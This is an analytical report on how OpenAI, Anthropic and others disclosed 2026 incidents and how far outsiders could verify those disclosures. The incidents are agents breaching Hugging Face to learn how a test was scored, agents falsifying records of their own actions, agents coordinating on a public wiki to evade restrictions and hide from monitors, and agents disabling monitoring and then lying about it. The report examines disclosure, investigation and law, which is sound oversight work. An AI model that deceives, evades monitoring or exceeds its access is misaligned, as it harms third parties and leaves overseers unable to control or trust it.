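- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate
- what the agents did before June 26 and after July 13, including most of their intrusion into OpenAI's own network

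According to The Decoder, METR had asked for more, proposing a full investigation that would also trace misbehavior to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited METR to 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR had marked a redaction.

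METR admitted that it didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who depends on being invited will have this problem. Air accident investigators usually don't, because the law lets them investigate without the airline's consent.

Another weakness was that the three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for them to read. Sol was one of the two OpenAI models known to have taken part in the attack, and it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators caught it making errors and describing malicious behavior too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They could perhaps have rechecked a sample of the transcripts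 inside OpenAI's offices with an open model like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had run on its own computers to study its logs.

### Where the outside report changed the story

The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents had wanted to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, they attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

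A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers out of reach, but this won't stop agents from trying to deceive whoever checks their work. METR also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in over 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests.

By late August, OpenAI's account had moved closer to METR's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names searching for solutions online as a main cause, but adds that most agents already had the right answer and that many kept going because of what they expected from the scorer. METR's work had informed OpenAI's report, so the report doesn't independently confirm METR's account. But the change suggests that the investigators improved the company's explanation as well as the public's understanding of it.

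Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt given to the agents, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had invited the agents to use any means available. METR also reported that the prompt clearly told the agents to exploit one particular weakness in the target software and warned that they would fail if they used another approach.

OpenAI wrote that before the incident, its models had never correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. METR cites an estimate by the test's makers that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. If this estimate holds for the tasks OpenAI used, at least 269 of them could not be solved as intended, and OpenAI's models must have been marked correct on at least 71 of those. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the models got their answers. The estimate is rough, but OpenAI could use its old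 test results to find out whether its models had been getting credit for unintended solutions long before July.

Most of the evidence for other parts of OpenAI's account comes from OpenAI itself. The company disclosed that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but said the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. METR could not examine who had known what, so it could not tell whether OpenAI had a communication problem or ignored a warning.

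OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Advisers hired by the company under scrutiny provide some check, but a weaker one than an investigator who publishes separately.

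One of OpenAI's reassurances was also narrower than it sounded. On July 28, the company wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the August technical report, says that another internal model, from the same family as the upcoming Astra, had used key material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator rights. The July statement was still literally true, because this happened in a separate test and involved OpenAI's own systems. But readers would have been wrong to infer that the next product had nothing to do with such behavior.

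### What Anthropic took back

Anthropic's first explanation turned out to be partly wrong. In July, the company wrote that Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the setup was more to blame than the model, and explicitly contrasted it with OpenAI's case.

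By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

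In its July post, Anthropic emphasized that its newest model had stopped on its own after recognizing that its target was real, and the company was cautiously optimistic as a result. But when researchers reran that model, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

I think this is the best correction of the cases so far, because Anthropic tested its own excuse and published the result when the excuse failed. It could do this only because its July explanation was precise enough to be proved wrong. Still, that gentler explanation was the public one for a month while journalists were comparing the two companies. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named "motivated reasoning" and recklessness as preliminary findings.

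Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs but missed others that also had internet access. In August, employees collecting transcripts for METR noticed the missed runs and found another incident among them, a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. Outsiders can't repeat a search of that size, but METR could check a random sample of the transcripts the search cleared.

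Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the one it considers most concerning. In July, it promised to publish the transcript within a week, but it was still announcing the release in September, so it appears to have missed its deadline by about a month. Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw each piece of evidence by itself. With the transcript, anyone can show the same pieces to other models or to security experts and count how many take them for a simulation. Repeating the main experiment is harder because it requires access to Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards.

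Anthropic also announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

### The testing company's share of the blame

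Irregular was involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's cases. Anthropic named Irregular but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration.

Meta may well be right about the misconfiguration. Irregular's settings and network logs could show whether the connection was open, who had opened it, and whether Anthropic's and Meta's tests shared the same fault. Irregular has reason to defend itself, so Meta would take some risk by accusing it falsely. But testing companies depend on AI developers for business and may prefer not to contradict one in public.

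A misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there. Anthropic discovered this when it examined its first explanation. To judge Meta's or Google's case, an outsider would need the agent's instructions and the transcript of what it did next.

Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to follow stricter rules. Before a test, they should confirm that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. The prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. A monitor should stop any run that leaves the permitted area. The public can't watch these tests, but the partners know the rules and could say if Anthropic dropped them.

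### Pauses that outsiders could not see

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by pausing some of their training. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic for several. The pauses were probably expensive, and OpenAI wrote of significant cost and delays to its research. The pauses also gave engineers time to repair the test environments before more agents could exploit them.

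OpenAI and Anthropic each paused only part of their work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On August 26 it wrote that this run was still on hold, and it later said the run had restarted on August 28. Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. By August 31, most of the training had resumed.

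Outsiders could confirm almost none of this. Even a data center's electricity use would not be proof, because a company can use the idle chips for something else. Anthropic also mentioned in its August post that it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and apparently no one outside the company noticed. If outsiders can miss a month-long freeze, they can't tell whether a company that announces one has carried it out.

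A later Indian Express article, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, draws on a METR report about Anthropic's research and lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic therefore did not stop developing new models for long. This fits its own description of a partial pause better than Nolan's summary, which said it paused training of unreleased models. The dates don't show which environments Anthropic switched off, or for how long.

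An investigator could check this from records of which training jobs ran on which chips. A company could also state in advance what it would have to demonstrate before resuming. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to validate its safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding with its largest run. But it published no threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met its own standard two days later.

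### An order to preserve evidence

Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident. According to TNW, this includes notes that the agents had left for future versions of themselves. Like the European Commission's order to X about Grok, the order doesn't make the evidence public, but it makes it risky for the company to delete material that a court or regulator might later want.

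Some evidence had disappeared before anyone outside knew about the attack. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service in early July, it also cleared the first message board, which agents had been using since May. OpenAI called this a side effect of the repair and may not have known then how important the messages were. The agents could also have destroyed evidence. By July 19, they had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted the second board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board but couldn't rule this out.

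The order can't recover what is already gone, but it would be especially useful if it also covered the deactivated model. As long as OpenAI keeps that model, investigators could run it under controlled conditions and find out whether a fix that works on newer models would also have worked on the one that led the attack.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more regular access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators. These outside experts work within a company and see its internal information as it develops, rather than arriving after an incident. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express, but that support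 doesn't commit them to admitting evaluators.

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic since the pledge, but neither resulted from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR had agreed to this work before Anthropic announced the new terms, which promise independent evaluators better access, and METR expects future reviews to follow different terms.

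METR had much deeper access, including to internal data and staff, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one year, and that by October this speedup was mostly due to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. The August investigation at OpenAI also predates Altman's promise.

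The two reviews show that giving an evaluator better access doesn't automatically let the public check more. The October review contained no redactions but was based on little beyond the company's own report. The evaluators saw far more in November, but readers had to trust them on most of it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what causes the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks.

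That is a serious argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, though doing so also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. It is a weaker argument for showing the evidence to only one evaluator. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might reach a different conclusion. Anthropic could let a second evaluator examine the material under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees with METR.

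METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If embedded evaluators get the same right, outsiders will at least know when a company is withholding the evidence behind a conclusion. Outsiders would also need to know who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they may report an incident that the company has not yet disclosed.

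## Disclosure after outsiders found the behavior first

On September 4, 2026, four researchers reported that AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had left thousands of messages for each other on a German wiki for programmers. OpenAI already knew about the messages but had not disclosed them. Because the messages were on someone else's website, the researchers could study them without an invitation from OpenAI, which METR and Redwood had needed to study the attack on Hugging Face.

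### How the researchers found the messages

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, told Reuters that they came across the activity in late August, without a tip, while searching the internet for unauthorized AI agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the team asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis.

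The wiki, called DSEwiki, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts by agents there, under more than 3,700 names, and about 1,000 more on other sites. The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web and used the wiki to share answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. They first managed to post on May 24, and most of the edits came in one week in June.

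A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and began deleting them, but the wiki had kept its edit history. The researchers used it to rebuild the deleted pages, which they published with the rest of their data. Willison turned the data into a public, searchable database, so readers can check the number of posts and their dates, and look for messages the researchers didn't quote. OpenAI didn't have the control over DSEwiki that Microsoft had over Tay's account, where it could delete the tweets itself.

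The wiki's records are also incomplete, because they contain the agents' posts but not their instructions, their reasoning or the name of the model. The researchers could prove that the posts existed, but they had to infer who was running the agents.

Some of the clues were weak. TNW pointed out that anyone can name an account after an AI lab, as many of these agents had done. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The best clue was a set of visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, which began on June 21 and looked like a person browsing the site. The agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief burst of edits in early July.

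These visits also help establish when OpenAI knew. Reuters reported on September 4, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". If an employee was reading the wiki on June 21, somebody at the company had known for almost eleven weeks by then. Both accounts can be true if the employee dealt with the problem without telling anyone senior, or if the importance of the posts became clear only after the attack on Hugging Face.

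It is also unclear whether an automated alert led the visitor to the wiki in June. OpenAI could answer both questions by publishing when and how it first learned of the posts.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI's first response was defensive. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report about that incident. Four people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. The spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false".

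Willison rightly called this denial quite narrow. It covers the legal team but none of the other people who allegedly resisted. It also refers only to "the incident", whereas the sources described a wider investigation, so the denial could be true even if OpenAI prevented that investigation. But the allegation comes from anonymous sources, and Willison found a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public websites.

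On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged in a post on X that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be reported in publications such as the system cards that accompany new models. (Misalignment means a model doing something its developer didn't intend.) OpenAI had handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because it affected the security of two companies. The wiki posts had looked to OpenAI like another example of behavior it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. OpenAI added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting this kind of misalignment.

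OpenAI confirmed the episode, but news reports of its reply don't mention it confirming the number of posts, the number of names or the dates. This matters little, because outsiders can count the posts themselves. But they can't count the agents, because one agent may have used several names. Only OpenAI has that figure and the number of other agents in the same training run that never used the wiki.

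The lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse for OpenAI's silence. OpenAI could have published a paragraph about the wiki without one, as it had recently done with a long report about Hugging Face. The claim that it had already described this behavior is a better excuse, and readers can partly check it by looking in the earlier publications for agents that write to other people's websites. But DSEwiki's moderator could not have learned from a general description whose agents were filling the site with spam. TNW made a similar complaint about the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes tries to evade oversight but withheld an instance it knew about.

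OpenAI complained that it had been unable to see the findings before publication, Gizmodo reported. Researchers who find a security hole normally warn the company first, so that it can protect people before attackers learn of the flaw. That reason hardly applies here, because OpenAI knew about the posts and most of the activity had ended in June. But with an early look, OpenAI could have told the researchers which posts on the smaller sites came from its agents.

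That attribution is still incomplete. Within days of the report, Fortune (2026) wrote that researchers had identified more sites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group, the Swarmchasers, that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. The researchers had also added ten previously undisclosed sites to their report. By September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

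Most of the volunteers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. Most of the new sites had no clear link to any company. Some of the posts may come from other developers' agents, or from people imitating agents after reading the news. OpenAI could check many of these cases by searching its agents' network records for the sites' names, and publish the matches. It said it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways", in SiliconANGLE's words, but outsiders can't tell who those parties are.

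### OpenAI's reporting process

On September 16, OpenAI published a reporting process, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to combine several cases or add them to a system card.

The process starts when an employee flags a case. Any employee may do this. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether the case affected anyone outside the company, and whether OpenAI should disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

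| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure, with little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, for example when OpenAI may have to notify others | None |

The cases that matter most to people outside OpenAI therefore have no deadline. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the slow track, which is for complex investigations involving third parties. The wiki posts also affected a third party, so they would probably have gone there too. If so, OpenAI could have followed its new process and still not disclosed the posts by September 4.

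Such cases can reasonably take longer, because an affected organization may need time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it, and a hasty report could name the wrong victim. But OpenAI could still give the slow track a deadline for a short first notice with the date, the type of behavior and the number of outside parties affected. It could publish the details when that is safe.

The six- and twelve-day targets are also hard to check because it is unclear whether the clock starts when a model misbehaves, when somebody notices, when an employee flags the case, or when the investigators choose a track. If it starts when they choose a track, OpenAI could meet every target by delaying that choice.

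ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff decide whether to publish. This is probably better than leaving the decision to the press office or the lawyers, particularly after the allegations in Reuters, but the staff are still judging whether to publish something that could embarrass their employer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI plans to develop "more objective" criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which suggests that the current criteria leave a lot to judgment.

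OpenAI has committed to disclosing every case that meets its criteria, including complex ones, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. But an outsider who suspects an omission would have to know about the case and show that it met the criteria. The published accounts of the process mention no way for an outsider to submit a case, appeal a decision, or see how many cases OpenAI has decided not to publish. Publishing that count would take OpenAI very little effort. If it announced every quarter that employees had flagged, say, 80 cases and it had published 12, readers would at least know how selective the reports were, and a former employee could contradict a false number.

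### The first six reports

All six cases involve models breaking rules or misleading people during training or testing. Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date OpenAI discovered most of them.

| What the models did | Discovered in 2026 | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Added unrelated instructions to summaries of their own work | August 9 | 38 |
| Added instructions to such summaries to hide mistakes from the user | July 9 | 69 |
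| Used an exposed API key without permission, then invented the figures they couldn't find | May 25 | 114 |
| Uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it as a source | May 25 | 114 |
| Used a software repository as a message board | May 25 | 114 |
| Shared files through a public website although the task allowed only local files | Not known | Not known |

Even the quickest of these reports took more than twice as long as the new twelve-day target. OpenAI had not yet committed to that target when it made them, but the delays are a useful baseline for later reports.

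Some of the behavior happened long before it was discovered. The Indian Express describes a model that, in October 2025, uploaded a file and tried to cite it. This is probably the case that OpenAI discovered on May 25, although the two accounts differ on whether the model had already found the right answer. If so, the behavior went unnoticed for about seven months. A disclosure deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten this kind of delay, and a company that looks less carefully will have fewer cases to report.

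OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and do not measure how often misalignment occurs. For example, it identified 27 summaries with unrelated instructions, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of summaries it searched. OpenAI also acknowledged that the six reports were an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents covered by the process, so the relatively mild cases in the table can't be assumed to be typical.

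OpenAI justified the new process by arguing that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". A written report only partly meets that standard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations for what an incident report should contain and what developers should keep and give investigators on request. The paper argues that the tools an agent used and its written reasoning can help identify the cause of an incident. OpenAI's reports cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behavior, which is a good start on the recommended contents of a report. There is no sign that the process entitles investigators to the underlying transcripts.

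OpenAI could remove the web address from the transcript in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, and then release the transcript. Researchers could give other models the same task and see how many also upload a file to cite. This would also test OpenAI's suggestion that its reports may help other developers find similar problems.

### What OpenAI has reported since

An October report from OpenAI is the first good test of the new process. In it, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the incidents to October 3 and October 6. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) appeared just after midnight on October 21, California time, so OpenAI must have published its report by October 20, twelve business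 days after the first incident and ten after the second.

OpenAI therefore met its target for minor investigations even if the time is counted from the incidents themselves. It also admitted that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what its agents had done, which fits its promise to publish before it fully understands a case. Six months earlier, it would probably have waited to report these incidents in a system card. They happened inside the company and affected nobody else, so it could easily have kept them private.

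The record is more mixed for incidents that affected others. According to Engadget, OpenAI has itself reported cases in which its agents hacked into or meddled with US government websites. But The Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only after third parties had reported them.

The timing was also poor in an Australian case. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not notify the government until September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. Testimony about the case followed on October 6. A health agency would want to know about an intruder on the day the developer confirms it, because it may have to check for damage and warn patients before its own logs expire. The new process might not have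 helped, because this case would belong in the slow track. Developers can take a few weeks to prepare a careful public report, but they should notify the owner of the affected system before it is finished.

Voluntary reporting can also bring bad press to the company that does it. When OpenAI published its six reports, it got headlines about rogue AI, while competitors that published nothing got none. As long as developers can avoid such coverage by staying silent, the most open company may look like the most dangerous one. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the wiki case proved the need for mandatory rules. OpenAI has called for an industry-wide standard and says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

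### Which incidents the law covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign. California's SB 53, which also requires incident reports, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely.

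| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as in California |
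| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
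| What the public sees | Nothing automatically | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 | A yearly report by the office |

These rules focus on severe harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the failures that have publicly embarrassed AI developers fall far below those thresholds.

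ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 predates the EU code and California's SB 53. If OpenAI released the same update today, SB 53 would almost certainly not apply, because a chatbot that flatters people is not out of its developer's control in any ordinary sense. The EU code might apply, since it covers serious harm to mental health. OpenAI would have to report a case if it had good reason to suspect that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's breakdown, but the report would be about the harm to that person. A flattering update that had not yet seriously harmed anyone would not have to be reported, even if OpenAI knew it was making the chatbot less honest with hundreds of millions of people.

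The instruction that made Grok bring up "white genocide" would be even less likely to count as a reportable incident. It caused no death, injury or cyberattack. A lawyer could argue that racist propaganda violates EU rules protecting fundamental rights, but would struggle to show which obligation a few hours of strange replies had infringed. xAI would probably conclude that it had nothing to report, so no regulator would receive the text of the instruction.

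It is less clear whether SB 53 covers the wiki posts. The law covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents on the wiki exchanged ways to evade restrictions and hide their behavior from human monitors, and nobody had set up the task to provoke this. Whether their behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only working to finish a web research task. A regulator could answer that agents able to coordinate in secret for weeks might do the same on a more dangerous task.

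OpenAI could plausibly argue that the posts did not amount to a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, because DSEwiki let anyone edit its pages and the damage was mostly spam. The attack on Hugging Face fits the description of a serious breach much better.

The October incidents fit the wording of the California law more closely than the wiki posts do. During ordinary work, one of the agents removed OpenAI's monitoring and then falsely told a user that it had not. Here too, OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company said it was assessing whether its agents had a general tendency to evade monitoring. Its findings could determine whether the law applies.

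In each of these cases, the developer initially decides whether the law covers the incident, as it does under OpenAI's own process. A false or missing report can lead to a fine, so the company has a reason to be careful. But regulators can only punish omissions they learn about. These laws also don't require a developer to tell the owner of the affected website, although separate rules on data breaches sometimes do.

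California's law has one advantage over OpenAI's process, which is that the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. The researchers who found the wiki posts could therefore have filed one. They might not have learned what came of it, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and the office's yearly summary must be anonymized and aggregated. Readers of that summary may not be able to tell whether it includes the wiki incident.
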